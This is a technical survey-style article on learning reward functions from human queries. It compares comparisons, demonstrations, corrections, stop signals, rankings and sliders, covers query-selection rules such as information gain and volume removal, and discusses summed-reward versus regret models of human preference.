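# Which Human Query Formats Best Support Learning Reward Functions

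## How a machine learns a reward function by asking people

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from that person's answers to questions. The machine learns a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to behaviour the person wants more. It can then search for behaviour that scores well, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in robotics, games, image generation and the tuning of large language models.

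The questions can take several formats. In a comparison, the person says which of two behaviours is better. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. A rating is a score for one behaviour, a correction changes what the machine is doing or proposes to do, and a stop signal halts it partway. Some formats take far more effort from the person than others, and they do not all provide the same information. Comparing them requires a common way to work out what any answer implies about the reward function, and a standard for how well the machine has learned it.

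### Why not write the reward by hand

An engineer could write the reward function by hand instead of asking people questions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a function would have to weigh for driving: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Someone has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 of them rewarded, among other things, a habit that usually accompanies good driving rather than an outcome people care about. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a driver or pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

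Even a complete list of considerations needs the right proportions. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses the name "misweighting" for a reward function with the right ingredients and the wrong weights. In one of its traffic simulations the reward function penalised lane changes too lightly. The resulting cars did worse by the true objective, and the damage appeared abruptly as the models grew more capable. (So a lane-change penalty was a mistake in one reward function and too small in another, which gives some idea of the difficulty.)

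Specialists find the weights hard too. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning to set the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which a program lands a spacecraft between two flags, so that they matched an expert's preferences about landings. Five participants saw only the total scores that their weights gave to pairs of video clips. They changed the weights about 50 times on average, and programs trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a single figure for how well their weights agreed with the expert. They made 44 changes on average, and their programs landed on the pad in 63% of trials. Both success rates are rough, because the groups were small and the standard errors are about 20 percentage points. The number of changes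 is stronger evidence that setting the weights takes a lot of work.

A reward function can also pass every test its designer thinks of and then fail. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that designers make sure the reward works in the situations they have in mind but cannot foresee the rest, such as a type of terrain that never came up in training. They therefore treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than a full definition of it. A person's choices, physical corrections and interventions are the same kind of evidence.

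### Trajectories, features and queries

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) work with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a person. Each run is a trajectory, which is a sequence of states (where the joints and the cup are) and actions. A trajectory contains too much detail for anyone to weigh item by item, so the researchers summarise it using features, which are measurements that might matter to somebody. Their features are the arm's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person, and how upright the cup stays. Adding up each feature over a trajectory ξ gives a short list of numbers, Φ(ξ).

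A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

A large positive weight on distance from the person means that the user wants the coffee well away from people, and a weight of zero means that the user is indifferent to that distance. The features are given, so learning the reward function means finding the weights, w. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how trajectories rank, so researchers usually cap the length of w at one.

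Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, in *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, describe the linear form as a common assumption that keeps the calculations tractable. Other researchers use neural networks instead. The linear form also depends heavily on the list of features. If the list leaves out noise, the arm can't learn to be quiet, however many questions people answer.

A query is one request to a person for information about the reward. "Which of these two runs do you prefer?" is a query, and so is "Take the arm and show how you would do it."

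### Every answer as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both a click on the better of two videos and a push on a robot's elbow as a choice from a choice set C, which contains all the answers the person could have given. For a comparison, the choice set is shown on the screen. For a demonstration, it is not listed, but it contains every trajectory, because the person could have performed any of them. A stop signal is also a choice, because the person could have let the machine continue.

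Reward functions score trajectories, but pressing the off switch is not a trajectory, so the model needs a grounding, written ψ, that maps each possible answer to one. Pressing the switch maps to the machine's trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still until time runs out. Leaving the switch alone maps to the trajectory the machine was about to complete.

What remains is how people choose. Jeon and colleagues assume that people favour answers whose trajectories have higher reward, though not infallibly:

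P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every answer c′ in the choice set. This model is called noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational, and its rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two trajectories is better by one unit of reward, the person picks it half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. Reliability also depends on the size of the gap. With β = 1 and a gap of a tenth of a unit, the person picks the better trajectory only about 52% of the time.

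Four formats fit the model as follows. The last column states what the answer implies if the person never errs.

| Format | Choice set | Grounding | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each stands for itself | The chosen trajectory has at least as much reward as the other |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Each stands for itself | The demonstration has at least as much reward as every alternative |
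| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The machine's trajectory, smoothly bent to pass through the new position | The actual push gives at least as much reward as any other push |
| Stop signal | Stopping the machine, or doing nothing | The run so far and then standing still, or the full run | Standing still from that moment has at least as much reward as carrying on |

The weak point is that the learner can't observe the choice set and has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse. When a person corrects a robot by pushing it, the guess determines how many inequalities the learner gets. If the person was choosing among all possible pushes, then the actual push was better than every other one, which gives the learner a long list of inequalities. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian,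 Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the new trajectory is better than the old one, so the same push gives a single inequality.

Ratings are harder to model as choices. Jeon and colleagues treat praise or punishment as a choice between the trajectory the machine performed and the one the person expected. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that people grade trajectories using cut-off points. It also models stop signals differently, as events that become more likely as mistakes accumulate. Any comparison of formats depends on assumptions like these.

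Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε, which in formal terms means taking the distribution with the greatest entropy under that constraint. The exponential rule follows, and a smaller ε gives a larger β. This is a good reason to use the model when one knows little about the person, but it is not evidence that people behave that way.

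*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) disputes the premise that people compare the summed reward of two trajectories. It proposes instead that people judge how far each trajectory falls short of the best decisions available. With unlimited comparisons, judgements of this kind provably identify a reward function that leads to the right optimal behaviour, whereas judgements by summed reward sometimes do not. Most work on query formats still uses summed reward.

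### From answers to probabilities

The learner starts with a prior P(r), a probability for each reward function under consideration. An answer c changes it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r, C) · P(r) / Z

Here Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the learner's probabilities over reward functions after the answers so far. Each answer shifts probability from reward functions that made it unlikely to those that made it likely.

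Suppose a coffee robot has two equally probable hypotheses, that the user cares mainly about the laptop or that the user cares mainly about elbow room. The robot shows one run that stays well away from the laptop and another that stays well away from the user. Each run earns one more unit of reward than the other under its matching hypothesis, and β is 1. When the user picks the second run, the probability of the elbow-room hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. A second such answer raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. If the user then picks the first run, it drops back to 88%. Each answer shifts the probability without making either hypothesis certain, so the robot can recover from a mistaken answer.

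The rule can combine answers in different formats. If the answers are independent of one another given the reward function, the machine can multiply their probabilities, so a demonstration, two comparisons and a stop signal can all update the same posterior.

Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for all but small problems, because Z is a sum over every possible reward function and, for a demonstration, the denominator of the choice formula is a further sum over every possible trajectory. Merker and colleagues approximate the posterior with random samples of w, while Baur and colleagues train a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior.

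When β is very large, the probabilities give way to plain logic. The person always picks the best option, so each answer becomes one or more inequalities. With a linear reward they all take the form that Larian and colleagues use for comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and stop signals alike:

w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

Here ξ⁺ is the trajectory that the answer favours and ξ⁻ is an alternative. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the learner discards the weights that violate it. The remaining weights form the feasible set, which represents the reward functions consistent with every answer. The volume of this set is a natural measure of how much ambiguity remains.

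Jeon and colleagues illustrate how human feedback rules out reward functions with a robot that crosses a room with a rug in it. The unknown weights concern walking on the rug, getting it dirty, and reaching a goal. Suppose the person compares two routes to the goal and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it. That answer rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but gives no information about the weight on reaching the goal. A demonstration of the route around the rug rules out the same reward functions, along with those that count against reaching the goal, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

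Hard cuts, which discard every reward function inconsistent with an answer, work well in proofs and with teachers who never make mistakes. But real people do make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward function.

### Which question to ask next

A learner can choose its queries at random or based on what it has learned so far, which is called active learning. Active learning matters most for comparisons, because the answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh point out.

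The usual yardstick for a query Q is its information gain, the expected fall in the learner's uncertainty about the reward from one answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it in two equivalent ways, where q is the answer and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits:

I(w; q | Q) = H(w | Q) − E[H(w | q, Q)] = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)]

The version on the left defines the quantity as the uncertainty about the weights before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. The version on the right is easier to use. It is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say minus the person's own uncertainty about what to say.

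Suppose eight sets of weights remain, all equally probable. That is three bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no answers could single out one of the eight. If four sets favour the first trajectory in a pair and four favour the second, an error-free answer leaves four sets, or two bits of uncertainty, so the query gains one bit. A pair that separates one set from the other seven gains only about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is mostly predictable.

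If the next query shows the person the same trajectory twice, the learner cannot predict the answer, so the first term is one bit. The person can only choose at random, whatever the true weights are, so the second term is also one bit and the difference is zero.

Most real questions lie between these cases. If the person picks the better trajectory only 73% of the time, the expected gain from an even split falls from one bit to about 0.16. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues give the example of a robot that needs to learn how fast it should move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. Volume removal, an older rule for selecting queries, can rank such questions highly, while information gain ranks them lower, provided that the model of the person is roughly right.

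Planning the best whole sequence of queries is computationally infeasible, so learners generally pick the query with the highest expected gain, one at a time. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse this policy can do than the ideal one. They also subtract a penalty from each query's gain, for example for the time it takes to answer. The learner should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the expected gain for every remaining query. In principle, the same calculation can rank query formats as well as individual queries, though someone still has to decide how many seconds of a person's time one bit of information is worth.

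### What "best" can mean

Which query format is best depends on the criterion. One criterion is accuracy, meaning how close the learned reward function comes to the true one. For linear rewards, a common score is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which equals 1 when they point the same way. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this score, notes that it has drawbacks, and also measures how well the learned reward function predicts comparisons not used in learning.

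The main drawback is that learning the weights is not the final goal. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that many different weights can lead to the same behaviour. A learner that maximises information about w will use queries on a weight that hardly matters, because it affects only a few trajectories, as readily as on any other. They propose selecting queries to learn what the reward function does, for instance how it ranks trajectories. How to measure the distance between two reward functions sensibly is a separate research problem. EPIC, one of the measures that Ellis and colleagues use, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss of reward, according to *STARC* (2023).

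The other main measure is regret, the true reward the machine loses by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Regret is most informative in settings the learner has not encountered. For example, Larian and colleagues generate 50 layouts of a small grid world, teach on 40 of them, and measure regret on the other 10.

To measure accuracy or regret, the experimenter must know the true reward function. Most studies therefore use a simulated teacher, a program that answers queries from a known reward function in place of a person. It makes errors only of the kind and at the rate its programmer chose. To know the true reward function with real people, the experimenter has to assign their preferences. Merker and colleagues told 12 participants what the coffee robot's objectives were, showed them three good trajectories, and had them answer as though those objectives were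 their own. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues instead asked participants which of two learned behaviours suited them better. This relies on people's actual preferences, but it doesn't measure how far the learned reward function is from the true one.

These measures can rank query formats differently even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers, comparisons leave a smaller feasible set than stop signals do. But when they had a simulated teacher answer a limited number of randomly drawn queries in a grid world with lava, stop signals produced lower regret in new layouts than comparisons did. The stop signals came just before the machine stepped into lava, and the reward function was mostly about avoiding lava. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so the learner got nothing useful from many of the comparisons.

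A third measure is the number of queries, which is the easiest to report. It counts a click and a physical demonstration equally, although users would not consider them equal. Measuring time and effort requires real people. Merker and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, to compare their participants with an earlier group who had guided the arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload also looked lower for comparisons, at 17.4 against 24.2, but with 12 people in each group that difference could easily be chance. It also nearly disappears when physical demand is left out, which suggests that comparisons reduced physical effort rather than mental effort.

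For some users, comparisons are more burdensome than other formats. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked 10 adults with paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move in a kitchen, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. A questionnaire with fixed levels took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments in the participants' own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comparisons were still unfinished when the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, with about 41 of 153 done. The list included every possible pair, and a learner that selected its queries would have needed fewer, so the result is stronger evidence against exhaustive comparison than against comparisons in general. The contrast between the other two formats is clearer, since the questionnaire was about two minutes faster but participants found free comments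 less demanding, both mentally and physically.

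## Choosing between two behaviours

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons because the alternatives are too hard for people in many tasks. Few people can steer a many-jointed robot arm through a good motion or perform an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and it is also hard to say how much reward a manoeuvre deserves. But people can usually say which of two behaviours they prefer.

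With only two options, the noisy-rational model takes a simple form that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

Here A ≻ B means that the person picks trajectory A. The probability depends only on the difference in reward. Adding ten points to both trajectories leaves the answer exactly as likely as before, so comparisons never reveal the overall level of reward. (This is usually harmless, but it causes trouble in tasks that can end early, as described below.)

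A learner can fit a reward function to a person's answers by searching for the one that makes those answers most probable. Each answer adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward function gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.1 when P is 90% and 2.3 when P is 10%. Learners that keep a full posterior use the same probabilities in Bayes' rule.

### What one answer can tell the learner

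A comparison can give the learner at most one bit of information. Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, which is at most one bit when there are two possible answers, minus the person's own uncertainty. Ten comparisons can therefore single out one candidate from at most 1,024, and they reach that limit only if every pair splits the remaining candidates evenly and the person never errs. Rankings and sliders can provide more information because they ask for more than which trajectory is better.

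With a linear reward, an error-free choice of A over B gives only one inequality on the weights w, namely w · Δ ≥ 0, where Δ = Φ(A) − Φ(B) is the difference in features. This restricts w to one side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to Δ.

Suppose the coffee robot's run A stays one unit further from the laptop than run B but passes two units closer to the user. Then Δ = (1, −2), and choosing A means that w₁ ≥ 2w₂, so distance from the laptop matters at least twice as much as distance from the user. This answer doesn't show whether the ratio w₁/w₂ is three or five. To distinguish those, the learner needs a pair that trades one unit of laptop distance for four units of distance from the user. Each comparison tests one trade-off, which depends on the pair the learner selects.

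Under the Bradley–Terry model, weights just on the wrong side of the plane lose little probability, and the loss grows with distance from the plane.

### Volume removal and the identical pair

Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by volume removal. The learner holds a large sample of possible weights. For each candidate pair it considers both answers, and multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would give that answer. The total falls below one, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. As Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule, the learner picks the pair that maximises

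min { E[1 − P(A ≻ B | w)], E[1 − P(B ≻ A | w)] }

Taking the minimum protects the learner if the person gives the less useful answer. The score is highest, at one half, when the learner considers both answers equally likely.

Sadigh and colleagues constructed queries by searching over continuous trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, instead of choosing from a fixed list. In simulated driving, their learner converged on the desired reward function faster than learners that did not choose their queries or did not construct them this way. Picking one pair at a time is also guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best possible strategy would remove, provided that the learner asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of that volume, this is about three times as many.

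Volume is the wrong measure. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved that a pair of identical trajectories achieves the highest possible score, even though the answer reveals nothing about the weights. Suppose there are eight possible sets of weights, each with probability 1/8. If four sets clearly favour one trajectory in a pair and four favour the other, either answer leaves four sets at 1/8 and reduces the other four to zero, so the total falls to one half. If the two trajectories are identical, the person can only guess, so every set of weights gives either answer a 50% chance. All eight sets drop to 1/16, and the total again falls to one half.

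Volume removal gives the two queries the same score because it measures the lost probability before the learner rescales what remains to add up to one. After rescaling, the first query leaves four candidates, while the second leaves all eight with their original probabilities.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues conclude that the method worked because optimisers are imperfect. A perfect optimiser would find the identical pair, which gives an uninformative question, but actual optimisers tend to get stuck at other peaks of the score first, and some of those are informative questions.

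### Questions people can answer

Information gain fixes the flaw by subtracting the person's own uncertainty, so the clear pair above is worth one bit and the identical pair is worth zero. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues show that identical trajectories score best under volume removal and worst under information gain.

The same subtraction leads the learner to avoid near-ties. In the table below, β = 1, half of the candidate weights favour A by the stated amount of reward, and the other half favour B by the same amount.

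| Difference in reward | Chance that the person picks the better one | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | one half | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 52% | one half | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 73% | one half | 0.16 bits |
| 5 | 99% | one half | 0.94 bits |

Volume removal ranks all four pairs equally, even though the last is worth about 500 times as much as the second.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues first tested information gain and volume removal on simulated teachers with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. The four tasks were an abstract linear system, a car driving near another car, a robot that knocks a falling capsule into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches among obstacles. The learner chose from 500,000 candidate pairs. With information gain, the learned weights aligned with the true ones faster in every task. The simulated teachers also made fewer mistakes than with volume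 removal, especially on early questions. They made only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen pairs, which suggests that the main source of error was volume removal's tendency to pick near-ties.

They then tested the rules on real people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task in a shuffled order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They were also less likely to report that they couldn't tell the two options in these questions apart, significantly so for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, participants in those two tasks watched the best trajectory under each learned reward function, and on average they preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

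This is good evidence that the questions were easier. The evidence that the learned rewards were better is a little weaker, since it rests on one pair of clips per person and task. Participants had also ranked the features by importance beforehand to help them answer consistently, so ordinary users may be less consistent. The method relies on a model of when people find a choice hard, and Bıyık, Palan and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the accuracy of that model.

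The same researchers also let people who can't decide answer "About Equal", which becomes more likely as the difference in reward shrinks. In their model, with the setting they used, a person shown two identical trajectories gives that answer about 46% of the time. Simulated teachers who had the option made fewer wrong choices, and learning sped up under both rules. Part of the improvement came from the information in the "About Equal" answers, since discarding them slowed learning in three of the four tasks. The option helped even when the learner did not know how large a difference the teacher could perceive. With the option, a pair of identical trajectories was no longer the ideal question under volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

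Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved a limit on how much is lost by picking one question at a time, but Ellis and colleagues, citing later work, state that no theoretical guarantee is known for information gain. This leaves the limit in some doubt, so the case for using information gain rests mainly on its experimental results.

Choosing good pairs also takes time, and the person has to wait. Bıyık and Sadigh proposed choosing ten pairs at once. The learner starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, then repeatedly finds the two most similar and drops the less informative one until ten remain. This filtering is needed because the ten highest-scoring pairs are nearly identical questions, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh point out. Batching requires more questions in total, since the learner can't adapt within a batch. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, ten people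 each answered 150 such questions for driving and 150 for tossing. Their learned preferences fell into two groups for driving and four for tossing, so the method picked up differences between people.

### When the reward is not a weighted sum

The methods above assume a linear reward function, in which more of a feature is always better or always worse. Such a function can't represent a preference for moderate speed unless someone builds a feature for it. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which trajectories with similar features probably have similar rewards. The reward function can rise and fall anywhere, and the Gaussian process also measures how uncertain the estimate is at each point. The learner still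 chooses pairs by information gain.

They tested it on mini-golf with a Fetch robot and ten people. Each person secretly assigned the scores 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and it wasn't given the targets' locations. A linear reward function always favours a shot near one of the corners of the speed and angle range, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

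Each learner got 15 comparisons. The researchers then measured how well each learner predicted five further answers per person, and people rated its best shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Choice of pairs | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

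The first row is significantly better than the other two on both measures (p < 0.05), though the percentages are rough because there were only ten people and 50 test answers. The flexible model with random questions also earned higher ratings than the linear model with carefully chosen ones. Good questions can't make up for a reward function that can't express what the person wants, but the task was designed to expose that weakness.

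The Gaussian process's flexibility can make learning slower. In simulations where the true reward was linear, it matched the linear model in driving and tossing. With a simulated swimming robot, which had ten features, it lagged behind the linear model and was still improving after 200 questions. Choosing each pair took about 80 seconds, even from a list of only 1,000 trajectories.

### Aiming at good behaviour

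Often the user only wants the robot to do the task well and doesn't care whether it can correctly rank two terrible attempts. A robot that chooses questions by information gain about the whole reward function will still ask about terrible attempts, because their rewards are uncertain too.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues made a simple change by requiring one trajectory in every pair to be the learner's current best guess, so the questions focus on whether any other trajectory is better. They compared the two versions on simulated teachers with 50 random reward functions per task. In driving and swimming, the constrained version reduced regret fastest at first, and it chose each pair in 0.12 seconds. As expected with this trade-off, it was poor at predicting comparisons in general. In driving, the unconstrained version eventually reached lower regret, probably because it kept exploring regions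 that the constrained version had ruled out too early.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning Using Maximum Regret*, take a more direct approach and look for two plausible sets of weights that would cause a large loss if confused. The learner computes the best trajectory for each set and adds up two losses: what a user with the first weights would lose by getting the second user's trajectory, and the reverse. It multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both sets, finds the pair with the largest result, and shows the person that pair's two best trajectories. Two sets of weights that lead to the same behaviour score zero, however different the numbers are. Ellis and colleagues report that this rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does. However, it requires a planner that can quickly compute the best trajectory for any reward function, and for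 many robots this computation takes a full round of reinforcement learning each time.

Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea and avoid the planner. The designer supplies a measure of how well two reward functions agree, such as whether they rank a set of trajectories alike. The learner then picks the question that should bring two random draws from its posterior into closest agreement on that measure. Once all the remaining reward functions agree on it, further questions are not worth asking, even if the weights differ. Choosing questions by information gain about the weights is a special case of this method.

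This matters most when people answer questions in one setting and the machine works in another. In one test, the learner asked about a Sawyer robot arm feeding a patient, but the reward function was meant for a different arm, the Jaco. In another, it learned writing preferences from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. The new rule beat information gain in both tests, and across all the experiments the improvement reached 85%. A simulated teacher gave every answer and was set to be right about 95% of the time. On the forum task, a rule built to predict answers also beat the ranking-based rule on the ranking-based rule's own measure, so the choice of measure is less clear-cut than the theory suggests.

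### Atari, simulated robots and language models

The methods above need a short list of features and dozens or hundreds of questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons could also train neural networks without such a list. A person compared clips one or two seconds long. The method fitted a neural network to the answers, using the Bradley–Terry model, to predict reward. Meanwhile, a second program learned to maximise that reward and supplied new clips to compare.

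In most tasks where simulated robots had to walk, run or balance, programs trained on 700 comparisons by people performed nearly as well as programs trained on the true reward. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. For Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons. The programs learned substantially in most of the seven games, but in several they did worse than programs trained on the actual score. In Q*bert the program never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it did better than a program trained on the score, apparently because people rewarded progress towards overtaking before the program had earned any points.

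Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differed. This only roughly approximates information gain, and in some tasks it did worse than random selection. Active learning has worked much better with small reward functions than with large ones. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues say that neural-network reward functions typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. That is well above the 2017 figures, but even 5,500 comparisons are too many for the owner of a household robot to make.

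A company that trains one model for millions of users can afford to collect comparisons, and fine-tuning large language models became their best-known use. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and each complete response counts as a single step.

Comparisons were still in use in 2025 and 2026, for instance in Merker and colleagues' coffee-robot study, and researchers were working on their weaknesses. One is the hard cut, which can't recover from a wrong answer. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) keeps the cuts but makes them more conservative within each batch of answers, so that a few wrong answers can't remove too much. The method matched or beat existing ones when the answers had no errors, and did significantly better when many were wrong. Known error rates like these generally come from simulated teachers, whose mistakes may be quite different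 from those of tired or distracted people.

### Do people add up the reward?

The standard model can mispredict people's choices between short clips. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps in the opposite direction. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either one, though most would surely pick the first.

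Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain such preferences by a clip's regret, its shortfall from the best available decisions. (This is a different use of the word from a learner's regret.) When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret(ξ) = V(start) − [R(ξ) + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that the robot could still collect from a given state. Five steps from the destination, V is −5. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If people choose by regret under the same exponential rule, they pick the first clip 98% of the time.

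In another of their examples, a car is near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids an imminent crash but gets scraped. Summed reward favours the first clip because only the second contains any damage.

Not knowing the overall level of reward also does harm here. Suppose every step of the delivery task earned two more points, so that each step gave +1 instead of −1. The answers to comparisons between clips of equal length would stay just as likely, but the best policy would be to wander forever and never deliver anything. In Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' grid worlds, learners that assumed summed reward performed very badly without a special fix, with both simulated and real answers. Regret avoids the problem because the extra points change which actions are best, and so change the answers.

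The researchers asked participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a delivery game. In the game, each move loses one point on white road and two on brick, reaching the destination earns 50, and running into a sheep loses 50. Regret predicted the participants' answers better than summed reward did, and the reward functions learned using regret led to better behaviour. These results are direct evidence against the standard assumption that people choose by summed reward, but they come from one small grid world with no element of chance.

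The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which novices often can't. It also assumes that they judge the decision and ignore luck, so that they would mark down a clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is put. Regret also requires more computation, because V depends on the reward function and the learner has to work out optimal behaviour again whenever its estimate of that function changes. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret fits human answers better, but summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and so much research builds on it.

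*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner is built to treat people's answers as based on summed reward, but people actually answer by regret. The learner fits numbers that explain the answers when added up over a clip. These numbers are the optimal advantage, which measures how much each action loses compared with the best one. The best action in any state scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so a machine that always picks the highest-scoring action behaves well. But the numbers reflect both what the person values and what was possible in that environment, so they may mislead a machine used in a different one.

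The dispute also matters less for some comparisons. The two models make identical predictions when both trajectories start in the same state and run until the task is over, with no chance involved. Comparing complete runs of a robot arm from the same starting position comes close to this case, while comparing two-second clips from the middle of a game does not. For language models, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that the most common fine-tuning method can be derived from either assumption. As its title suggests, the paper is also about reducing the mismatch by getting people to answer in the way the learner assumes.

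## Answers that say more than which is better: rankings, degrees, reasons and words

A pairwise comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, however well the learner chooses the pair. Several research groups have therefore kept showing trajectories side by side but asked for more informative answers. The person can rank several trajectories, mark on a slider how much better one is, name the feature that decided their choice, or describe a change in words. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, groups pairwise comparisons, best-of-many choices, rankings and sliders together as "comparative feedback".

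An answer chosen from N possible answers can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. The table uses the settings of the studies described below.

| Format | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Best of six | 6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ranking of six | 720 | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
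| Comparison plus one of seven reasons | 14 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

Real answers fall well short of these ceilings, because people make mistakes and because the learner can often predict part of the answer.

### Picking the best and ranking the rest

A best-of-many choice uses the same noisy-rational formula as a pairwise comparison, with K trajectories in the choice set instead of two. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues define their queries this way, although their experiments used pairs. An error-free choice of the best of six gives five inequalities, one against each rejected trajectory. It gives no information about the order of the other five, so it yields less information per clip than a pairwise comparison.

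A full ranking recovers that order. The usual model, called Plackett–Luce, treats a ranking as a series of best-of-many choices. The person picks a favourite, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and so on. For three trajectories,

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)) + exp(βR(C))] × exp(βR(B)) / [exp(βR(B)) + exp(βR(C))]

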